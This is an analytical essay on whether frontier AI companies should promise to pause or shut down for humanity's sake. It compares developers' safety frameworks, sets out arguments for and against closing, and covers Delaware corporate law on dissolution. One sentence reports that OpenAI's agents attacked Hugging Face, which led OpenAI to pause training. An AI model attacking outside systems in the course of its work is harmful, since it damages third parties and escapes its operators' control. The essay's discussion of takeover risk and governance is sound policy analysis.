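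This is close to what the 2023 promise would have required. Anthropic found that its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was about to train, and it waited. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the wait, and an outsider who thought in January that the safeguards were still inadequate would have had no published rule to hold the company to.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham, given how publicly Amodei had described the delay. A third pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

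Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

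A second measure in the same essay may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable, in order to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the median delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Lifland stresses that all these estimates are uncertain. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic would continue the experiment for years if necessary.

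If the six-week pause leaves the model's weights much harder to steal, Anthropic will have achieved its stated aim, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. But when Amodei argued for slowing down in his September essay, he said that "even an extra year or two" would allow enough alignment work to reduce the risk greatly. What Anthropic has done alone is very small by comparison, which is presumably why he keeps asking for legislation. The pause also shows that a company without a binding rule may stop for a few weeks when its circumstances allow, but not that it would stop permanently. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development in general as "infeasible and undesirable".

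### How other developers' frameworks compare

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These commitments are the nearest thing to an industry-wide promise about stopping. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

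As written, this is a strong commitment, with no exception for what rivals do. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, nobody can enforce the commitments, and they are about abandoning a particular model, so a company could honour them fully and start on another model the next day. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is in tension with them, since it allows the company to proceed despite high absolute risk if its own contribution is small. Anthropic could reply that a risk other developers would create anyway does not exceed its threshold, and because Anthropic sets that threshold itself, nobody could prove it wrong.

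The signatories were supposed to fill in the details in their own safety frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's policy with those of four other developers as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It can train models that outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic | Pause training or delay release | Extreme emergency |
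| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are careful, and it cannot show that the risk is contained | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases also the board and trust | Delay development and release | A close race with a careless rival |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, with board oversight | Halt further development | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
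| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | A corporate governance body | Withhold general release until the safety case is adequate | Its adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior leadership | Stop development and restrict access | The model must add something that other tools do not |
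| xAI | Running a system would unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | xAI | Shut the system down temporarily | The shutdown ends once xAI has a narrower response |

OpenAI's rule, in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, is the clearest of these about halting development. OpenAI's pause in 2026, when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, fits the rule well. Before OpenAI relaxes its requirements under its exception for rivals, it must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

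Google DeepMind's reservation is vaguer and potentially wider, because it could apply to the whole framework. According to Semafor, the company's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Meta has no explicit clause about rivals, but the word "uniquely" has a similar effect. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model would no longer be the only means of causing the harm. The first company to act carelessly can therefore loosen the limits on several others, and the frameworks could all weaken without any company breaking a rule.

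xAI's provision is about an emergency with a running system. It is the only one in the table that involves shutting something down, and what it shuts down is a product.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, made no shutdown commitment in its founding announcement, even though it had safety in its name and no products to sell. It said that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that its safety work stayed ahead. Keeping that promise would mean slowing down if safety fell behind, but the founders did not say how they would recognise that or what they would do if safety never caught up. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments and so accepted the same undertaking about individual models as its Western rivals, but DeepSeek, which is better known abroad, did not sign.

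### Has any developer promised to close for good?

No frontier AI developer is known to have promised to shut down if that would serve humanity. There is more evidence about Anthropic than about the others, because successive versions of its scaling policy and the purpose clause of its certificate of incorporation are public. These contain promises to pause and to delay, but none to close. Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so one of the other developers may have strengthened or dropped its halt provision since 2025. Some of the most important documents are also private. loops points out that, as of October 2026, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or the voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party.

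The two statements closest to a promise to stop permanently are both from 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. Each statement gives a reason for giving up frontier work permanently, but neither company has included that reason in its certificate of incorporation, or even in its safety framework.

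## Would a promise to shut down serve humanity?

A frontier AI developer might one day be right to shut down even if it was wrong to promise to do so years earlier. The directors in office at the time will know things that no one could have known when the company made the promise, such as how dangerous the latest models are and how close rivals have come. But they may also have strong reasons of their own to keep the company open.

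### Closing as a signal

In *A Frontier AI Company Should Shut Down* (June 2026), Michael Dickens argued that a frontier developer, no matter which, should close and announce why. He thought it very unlikely that any company would do this, and he did not expect a closure to produce good regulation by itself. But he argued that the present strategy, in which developers race ahead and do a little safety research on the side, had even worse odds.

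Dickens mainly argues that closing would be a costly signal, one that people believe because only a sincere sender would give up so much to send it. A warning alone requires little sacrifice. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI safety in September 2026, experts told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). It would be much harder to say that of a company that had just given up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Dickens expects that governments would take notice, and that rivals who say they would slow down if others did would have some evidence that coordination is possible.

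A short delay is a far weaker signal of a company's motives than a commitment to shut down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced a training delay and a 14-day wait. A company that cared only about its share price could have made the same announcement, although one morning's trading proves little.

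*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a piece of fiction, asks readers to imagine that Philip Morris had stopped expanding and advertising in 1952, when research showed that heavy smokers had much higher rates of lung cancer. The public would have found that harder to dismiss than another medical study. No tobacco company did this, and a commenter on Dickens's post looked for a large company that had closed for a similar reason and could not find one. Small AI companies have closed over safety concerns. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI after deciding that its product was too dangerous, and Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes another case. These closures show that founders will sometimes shut down a company when they believe its product is too dangerous,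 but neither company was a frontier developer, so the closures don't show how governments would respond if one shut down.

Dickens cites an earlier and more cautious discussion, Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), which draws up a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent a takeover of the world by AI or by people using it. Magma might end up handing its research over to AI systems it can trust, joining a long coordinated pause, or choosing what Clymer calls "self-destruction", in which it slows down alone and lets its rivals overtake it. Self-destruction would free Magma's staff and chips for safety work and take some pressure off the leading company. It would also make Magma's warnings more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect a trailing company of wanting a slowdown so that it can catch up.

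Clymer would always choose the coordinated pause if it looked achievable. If it did not, he weakly believes that a leading company should stay in the race and that a company about to fall decisively behind should self-destruct, since it will soon lose its influence anyway.

A struggling company would lose less influence by shutting down than the leader would, but its exit would persuade few people. Several people who replied to Dickens on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong predicted that the public would take a closure as an excuse for losing, or as a sign that the AI bubble was bursting. A reader of Clymer's plan guessed that there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the major actors would listen if OpenAI, which the reader then considered the leader, shut down after its AI had done something extremely dangerous, but thought that everyone would ignore a closure by a company that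 was behind. The most convincing exit would therefore be the leader's, and the leader has the most to lose by closing.

### Refusing to take part

In the announcement Dickens imagines, the company also says it does not want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. This argument about complicity does not depend on how anyone else reacts. For example, a doctor may refuse to assist in torture even if a rougher colleague will take over.

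Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, accepts much of this argument. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. Yet he joined Anthropic, and he does not think it should now shut down unilaterally.

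The comparison with torture is imperfect. A torturer is certain to harm a particular person, whereas an AI developer exposes people to a risk they may survive and benefits they may enjoy. Societies allow many risky activities, such as running chemical plants, but usually under rules made by someone other than the company. The complicity argument is strongest where such rules are missing.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

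If taking part in frontier AI development is simply wrong, it is wrong today, and a promise to stop at some later level of danger comes too late. The complicity argument supports a shutdown commitment only if the argument treats some level of risk as tolerable and a higher level as intolerable.

Most people who stay do so on the grounds that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Carlsmith considers this the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence at present, but it could stop applying. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build one. A developer that cites its rivals as its reason for racing should be able to say what it would do if that reason disappeared.

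### The case for staying in

The main reply to Dickens is the replacement argument, which holds that if a careful developer closes, its customers, investors and staff will go to companies that may be less careful. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed. One commenter on Dickens's post imagined the head of an unscrupulous rival telling investors, the day after a shutdown, that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, but that his own company had a new technique to make it safe.

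Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody stopped. A company might still stop if it thought its rivals would reason the same way and reach the same decision. Carlsmith doubts that this works for AI, because some developers' stated beliefs and intentions suggest they would continue regardless.

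Those intentions may be softening. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. But agreeing committed them to little, and neither the US nor the Chinese government did the same. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the hard part of any pause is getting rival states to commit to the institution that would oversee it, particularly if they would have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage.

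A visible accident might do more to change minds than a shutdown. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Some of Dickens's readers thought a shutdown would have a large effect only if people could already see other signs of danger. If so, its timing would be very important.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to somebody driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 is not enough, because the driver does not know where the edge is and needs to stop. The comparison works well for the industry as a whole, but it leaves out the other cars when applied to a single company. All of humanity is a passenger in each car, so stopping one does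 not save anybody if another goes over the edge.

Amodei gives a further reason to stay, which is that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. A careful developer can test its models better, publish its safety research and press for regulation from a position of authority. Carlsmith thinks such work makes Anthropic a net benefit to the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also warns that anyone imagining the world without Anthropic has to consider what its staff would be doing instead.

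Dickens replies that the companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He adds that many kinds of research don't need a frontier model, and that a former developer could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' latest ones. Such access seems harder to get than he suggests, since a rival would have little reason to let a public critic examine its newest system. But he is right that much safety research doesn't require a developer to stay at the frontier.

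Shutting down could also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A delay could therefore lead to many deaths. But this argument conflicts with the argument that rivals would replace a company that closed. If rivals quickly filled the gap, the closure would hardly delay cures, and if it did delay them substantially, it would probably slow the dangerous work too. Opponents of closing therefore cannot use both arguments at full strength, unless the closure leads to rules that slow everybody.

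A closure could also backfire politically. One reply to Dickens predicted an intense backlash that would turn technology executives, researchers and pro-business politicians against AI safety. Another expected the American government to demand the company's models, chips and research on national security grounds, though a third put the chance at only about even. In either case, the company would have given up its influence and might have made the remaining developers more dangerous.

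### Leaving the race and keeping the company

Many of these objections are to dissolving the company, but a developer can leave the race without dissolving. Dickens's alternative is for the developer to spend its whole budget on safety work. Several of his readers preferred that the company stop training new frontier models but keep selling its existing ones. One of them, Aleksei Khvostov, asked whether the world needs "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race".

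A developer that leaves the race without shutting down keeps its safety researchers together and can still guard its models against theft. Sales of its existing models would pay for the research, at least for a while. As rivals improved their own models, customers would leave, and the promise to spend the whole budget on safety would apply to a shrinking budget. Leaving the race would still be an expensive signal, since investors value frontier developers mainly for the models they have not yet built.

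However, this option leaves the company able to change its mind, which Lifland sees as an advantage. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to signal seriousness to China, negotiating an international slowdown, and resuming slowly if China proves determined to race. This gives the other side a reason to negotiate because the pause could end, whereas a dissolved company has nothing left to offer in exchange for anyone else's restraint. But the freedom to resume also makes the halt less believable, and a sceptical rival might wait for the company to return.

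### How likely would a response have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows which of these disagreements matters most. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer stays in business. If it closes, there is a chance *q* that governments respond with rules they would not otherwise have made, and these cut the risk by 5 percentage points, to 5 per cent. If governments do not respond, less careful rivals take over the work and the risk rises by half a point, to 10.5 per cent. The expected risk after closing, in per cent, is

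5*q* + 10.5(1 − *q*) = 10.5 − 5.5*q*.

Closing lowers the risk only if this is less than 10, so *q* must be greater than 0.5/5.5, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if the rules would cut the risk by *b* points and closing without them would add *h* points, the break-even chance is *h*/(*b* + *h*).

| Cut in risk if rules follow (points) | Rise in risk if they do not (points) | Break-even chance of rules |
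|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

If the 15 per cent guess by Clymer's reader is right, closing would be only just justified on the original numbers, because it would lower the expected risk from 10 per cent to about 9.7. If losing the careful developer added 2 points to the risk instead of half a point, closing would be a mistake, because it would raise the expected risk to almost 11 per cent.

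The formula does not include the starting risk of 10 per cent, although that risk limits how much the rules can achieve. If the starting risk were 50 per cent and both effects were five times as large, the break-even chance would still be 9 per cent. That may be why people who share an alarming estimate of the danger, as Coxon and Hubinger seem to, can disagree about what to do.

Much of the argument is therefore about *h*, the harm done by removing one careful developer. Dickens thinks the companies' safety research achieves little, so he should put *h* near zero. *h* could even be negative if the company's exit slowed the whole field, and closing would then reduce the risk even if governments did nothing. Amodei believes a careful company lowers the overall risk, which implies a much larger *h*. Nobody has a good measurement of *h*, and the people with the most information about it work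 for the companies.

Estimates of *b* also vary widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under the plan that needs the most political will and 75 per cent where there is almost no dedicated effort. A closure that moved the world part of the way from the second situation to the first could reduce the risk by far more than 5 points. But Greenblatt would put most effort into the plans between those extremes, which rely heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. That is a reason to keep careful people inside those companies.

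The example leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone who thought delaying those benefits was as bad as adding half a percentage point of catastrophic risk, whether or not rules followed, would need *q* to be above 18 per cent. This shows that closing could be right under assumptions that serious people hold, which is enough to make a promise worth considering, though not enough to show that any developer should close today.

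### Why not leave it to future directors?

The strongest reason to promise in advance is a commitment problem: people may know now what they ought to do later but expect not to want to do it when the time comes. A developer's founders can write a shutdown rule while the company is small and its shares are worth little. If the rule ever applies, the people deciding will probably hold valuable stock, manage thousands of employees and have spent years believing in the company's work.

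According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares reached $98.85 on 30 November 2026, so someone with 10,000 of them owned almost a million dollars' worth. Closing the company would destroy most of that. The prospect of this loss could bias even an honest owner's judgment, and a small bias would be enough to change the decision. In the example, a director who estimates *q* at 6 per cent will keep the company open and one who estimates it at 12 per cent will close it, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

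Carlsmith recognises this danger in his own case. He writes that holding equity could make him less inclined to push in directions that would hurt Anthropic commercially, and he planned his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy and public research, but he wishes he were more confident that it would. If the most worried employees resign, as Coxon did, those left to make the decision will also tend to be more comfortable with carrying on. Whether companies actually drift in this way is an empirical question, but the incentive is clear.

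One of Dickens's readers on LessWrong concluded that a developer about to sell shares to the public should first secure its ability to shut down. Before the sale, the founders need the consent of relatively few investors, whereas afterwards they need it from people who bought shares expecting growth.

A written clause would also give legal protection to directors who already wanted to shut the company down, since they would not have to rely on the general wording of its purpose. Dickens thinks fear of a lawsuit is a terrible reason to risk everyone's life, and morally he is right, but a director facing a lawsuit may need more than a moral argument.

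The clause would be fairer to investors too, since they could take it into account when they bought shares. If they thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the clause would leave them with nothing, they might pay roughly 5 per cent less. The discount should be smaller if the clause would mostly apply when the shares were about to lose their value anyway, for instance because the company had lost control of its models.

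Rivals might believe a binding clause more readily than a statement of intent. In a June 2026 passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so, but a rival cannot safely base its plans on an expectation. However, if a binding promise took no account of what rivals did, a competitor that knew the company would have to close once models became dangerous enough could keep developing its own and wait to take over the company's customers.

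A promise might also make an eventual closure more persuasive as a warning. When a company closes without warning, outsiders can say that it was losing to its competitors. That explanation is much less convincing if the company wrote a precise rule while it was winning and closes because independent testers have found that the rule applies. Governments could then treat the closure as evidence that a particular danger had arrived, because the company defined that danger before it could know whether it would be ahead or behind at the time.

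### What a promise could cost

Clymer argues that a leading developer should usually wait, partly because it "can always self-destruct later". In his plan, the right choice depends on facts nobody can know in advance, such as whether rivals are willing to coordinate and whether slowing down would make the company's advocacy more credible. A rule written in 2026 may depend on tests that are no longer meaningful by 2028.

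This is a good reason to be careful about the wording, but it assumes that future leaders will be willing to close the company. Flexibility has little value if they will always find a reason to carry on. A company could give its directors an express power to close it without a duty to do so. That would keep the flexibility and provide the legal cover, but it would not solve the commitment problem.

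The opposite danger is closing by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company applies its trigger in 100 different situations, that closing would be right in 10 of them, and that the trigger is correct 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the company should close. It would close the company in 9 of the 10 situations where that is right, and in 9 of the 90 where it is wrong. Half of the closures would be mistakes, each of which would remove a careful developer. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a needless closure may accept this, but it is a reason to prefer triggers that rarely give false alarms, and to allow time for a second look before the company does anything irreversible.

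A promise to shut down can also serve only to improve a developer's reputation. It may help the developer recruit worried researchers and reassure regulators long before anyone finds out whether it will be kept, and if the trigger is vague enough, nobody will ever find out. The promise is a costly signal if the company amends its certificate of incorporation and accepts a lower share price, but not if it only adds a paragraph to its website.

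An empty promise could do harm if governments accepted it in place of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He wants readers to take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. On this view, a voluntary shutdown clause may be welcome, but only if lawmakers do not treat it as a reason to delay regulation.

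### "If it serves humanity's interest"

The simplest shutdown clause would commit a company to close if closing would serve humanity better than continuing. This is nearly circular, because a company whose mission is to benefit humanity already has to choose whatever benefits humanity most, including closing. The clause adds no information about when closing would be the better choice.

A promise to shut down would have at least some effect. At Anthropic, an express clause would settle whether a company whose purpose is to develop and maintain AI may close to serve its mission. The clause would add less at OpenAI, whose mission does not require it to build AGI itself.

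But the wording doesn't help with the commitment problem, because the condition depends on a judgment that the directors' interests might distort. To apply it, they would have to estimate how governments would respond, how much harm the company's absence would do and how much the delayed benefits are worth. Two directors with different values of *q* could follow the clause faithfully and vote in opposite ways. A board could always avoid closing, without breaking the clause, by concluding that closing would not serve humanity. To bind anyone, a clause has to refer to something that people can check without first settling that question, such as a failed test.

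Such a promise also raises the question of who is entitled to judge humanity's interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards for AI. Saunders similarly proposes that whoever makes high-risk decisions should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. No company has a mandate from humanity, and neither does any single government, since most of the people exposed to the risk cannot vote in its elections.

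These objections apply more strongly to building dangerous AI than to stopping. A company that continues exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted, while one that stops deprives them of something it had no general duty to provide. If they want it badly enough, governments can pay someone to build it under public rules. A developer therefore needs less authority to stop than to continue, and it does not have to speak for humanity to decline to endanger it. Stockholders have the clearest claim that a closure wrongs them, and a clause they accepted when they bought their shares would answer much of that claim.

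## Could the law enforce such a promise?

If directors closed a thriving company for humanity's sake, an investor who thought they had no right to do so would probably sue in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties in companies registered in that state. The opposite case could also arise, in which the condition for a promised shutdown is met, the directors keep the company running, and someone tries to make them stop. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in both cases. A board that wants to close may have more freedom than the sale of Twitter suggests, and a board that wants to continue faces little legal risk.

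### May directors close a thriving company?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Courts give directors freedom through the business judgment rule, a presumption that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A board could rely on the rule to close a frontier developer if it thought the next model would expose the company to ruinous lawsuits, because avoiding ruin serves stockholders.

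The rule protects directors much less if they admit that they are sacrificing the stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned about 28 per cent of Craigslist, a classified advertising website whose founders charged for very few advertisements and saw the site as a community service. The founders adopted a plan to stop eBay from buying more shares, partly to protect the site's culture after their deaths. The Court of Chancery struck the plan down because people who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. The founders could keep most advertisements free, since nobody had challenged that. But a closure would permanently take away the stockholders' investment, and directors who openly justified it by humanity's interest would risk the same ruling.

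Delaware law defines stockholders' interests more narrowly than whatever benefits them as people, so closing a company to protect them, along with everyone else, from an AI catastrophe might not count as serving those interests. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor in Meta argued that its directors should consider the damage the company did to the rest of the economy, because most of its stockholders also owned shares in other companies. The court dismissed the claim on the ground that directors serve investors as stockholders of that one company.

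The directors of a PBC have a better defence. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter counts the "reduction of negative effects" on people as a public benefit, so a lower risk of catastrophe could qualify. When directors balance that benefit against stockholders' returns, section 365(b) treats them as having met their duties to stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

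The Court of Chancery applied this protection on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. When control of an ordinary corporation changes hands like this, its directors must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. The court dismissed the investors' claims, holding that this duty does not apply to PBC directors because it conflicts with their duty to balance.

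The ruling makes a lawful closure more plausible but does not settle the matter, because MPower's directors were trying to keep their company alive. The investors also conceded that the directors were disinterested and objected only to how they had searched for better offers. A stockholder in a closed AI company would argue that directors have not balanced three interests if one gets nothing. The directors could reply that they weighed the loss and found it smaller than the danger. They would probably win if they had kept good records, because people who run frontier developers say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it would be hard to argue that no sensible person could act on that belief. However, the court left open whether it might review some PBC decisions more strictly, by asking whether the balance was reasonable.

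A nonprofit's directors need only show that closing serves its charitable purpose, and its assets must then go to other charitable uses.

### How a company dissolves

The freedom to favour a closure does not include the power to complete one. For a stock corporation, including a PBC, the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter sets out roughly these steps.

1. The board resolves that dissolution is advisable. A majority of all the directors must agree, not just a majority of those at the meeting.
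2. The board notifies the stockholders and calls a meeting.
3. The holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock vote in favour. Shares whose owners stay away count against the proposal, so if 30 per cent do not vote, it needs more than 71 per cent of the votes cast.
4. The company pays its state franchise taxes and files a certificate of dissolution. The board can reserve the right to change its mind before this, even after the stockholders have approved.
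5. The company survives for at least three years to settle lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts, but may not continue its business.
6. The stockholders receive whatever is left.

The third step lets the people with the most money to lose veto the dissolution. It also applies to a PBC, so a board that section 365(b) fully protects could still be unable to dissolve the company. A nonprofit whose members have no vote can skip this step, because a majority of its directors in office can approve the dissolution.

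Halting frontier work is much easier. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business, which includes deciding which models to train. Unless the certificate of incorporation says otherwise, the directors could end frontier work at a single meeting and keep the company operating to sell its existing products. Stockholders who disagreed would have to sue or elect a different board.

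Section 271 requires a majority of the outstanding stock to approve a sale, lease or exchange of substantially all of a company's property. OpenAI could therefore stop competing with another project without a stockholder vote, but it would need one to sell that project nearly all its models and chips. The section does not mention destroying property, so a board might be able to delete the company's models without a vote, although investors would probably sue it for waste.

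### What creditors could demand

A frontier developer owes suppliers and lenders money for chips, electricity and data centres under multi-year contracts. A dissolving company can deal with its creditors in two ways. Under the more formal procedure, it gives them at least 60 days to present their claims and offers security to those whose claims depend on future events. The court then decides how much the company must set aside for pending lawsuits and for claims likely to appear within five years, a period the court can extend to ten. Under the simpler procedure, the company draws up its own plan, which must provide for claims likely to appear within ten years. For an AI developer, these might include claims for injuries caused by models it had already released.

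Creditors cannot normally forbid a solvent company to close, but they could defeat the purpose of closing. A developer that merely halts its frontier work still has to pay for computers it no longer needs, while its revenue falls. If it defaults, lenders can sell the property it pledged to them, and section 272 lets them do so without a stockholder vote. The most likely buyer of pledged chips is another AI company. In bankruptcy, creditors would also press for the sale of the trained models.

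### Who could make the directors stop?

Suppose instead that the trigger has occurred and the directors keep the company running. Nearly everyone would be in danger, but almost no one could sue. Under section 365(b), a director of a PBC owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Users, neighbours and the general public therefore cannot sue the directors for failing to pursue the benefit, and neither can employees unless they own enough stock.

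Stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, but section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. At OpenAI's valuation in April 2026, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $16 billion. At Anthropic's share price at the end of November, $2 million buys about 20,000 shares. Listing a company therefore lets a few employees or a small fund bring a case that previously only its largest investors could have brought.

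The plaintiffs would then have to win, but section 365(b) protects directors who keep the company open as well as those who close it. A board that studied the danger, took advice and voted to continue has made an informed decision, and many people of sound judgment would have voted the same way. The directors' own shares could bias them towards staying open, but this does not help the plaintiffs much. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest when directors balance interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. Even if the plaintiffs won, the court might only tell the board to weigh the interests properly, and the board could then reach the same result.

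A certificate of incorporation can make the duty stricter. Under Section 365(c), a disinterested director's failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise, so by default a company can shield its directors from paying damages for it. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on the standards it uses to measure its public benefit and how well it has met them. It does not have to make the report public unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

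Attorneys general have wider powers, especially over nonprofits. They can investigate a charity, sue directors who misuse its assets and ask a court to remove them. They can also object when a charity wants to transfer its business, and Delaware and California used that power to obtain conditions from OpenAI in 2025. But an attorney general enforces the purpose a nonprofit already has, and a purpose of developing AI for everyone's benefit does not specify when the work must end. Attorneys general also choose their own cases, so citizens can petition them but cannot compel a lawsuit.

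Under section 284, Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's certificate, including a for-profit company's, for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then wind the company up. This comes closest to a public power to force a shutdown, but it would be hard to use against a developer whose work was legal, because breaking a promise on a website is not obviously an abuse of corporate powers.

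### A clause that takes effect by itself

Delaware law does not let a company's certificate end the company automatically when an event occurs, such as independent testers finding that it has lost control of a model. A company might want such a clause if it could not rely on anyone to enforce its promise. But under section 102(b)(5), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a certificate may limit a company's life only "to a specified date". Section 102(d) lets most provisions of a certificate depend on outside facts, but it excludes the limit on a company's life.

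A fixed end date does take effect automatically. A company whose certificate of incorporation sets its end date as 31 December 2030 would expire that day even if nobody filed the paperwork. But whoever sets the date can't know whether or when AI will become dangerous, so the company might expire while it was doing useful work or continue after it should have stopped.

A clause about the company's purposes or powers is more promising, because section 102(d) lets such provisions depend on events, including a decision by an outside person or body. The certificate must clearly explain how the event changes the provision. For example, it could allow the company to train frontier models only until a named group of testers reports a certain result. The company would then continue to exist but lose its authority to train new frontier models, and neither the board nor the stockholders would need to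 vote.

If the directors ignored the clause, someone would still have to go to court to enforce it. Under section 124 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a stockholder can ask a court to stop a company from doing something its certificate does not authorise. The Attorney General can do the same, and can also ask the court to dissolve the company. The clause would therefore give the state much firmer grounds for suing than a general accusation of misuse. Courts are also more used to forbidding a particular activity than to deciding what serves humanity.

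A clause that requires the company to dissolve would be weaker. Under Section 275, dissolution must be advisable "in the judgment of the board", and a clause written years earlier cannot replace that judgment. Stockholders must then approve the dissolution. Section 102(b)(4) lets a certificate require a larger majority than the law does but does not provide for a smaller one, so a court might well refuse to enforce a clause that tried to avoid the vote.

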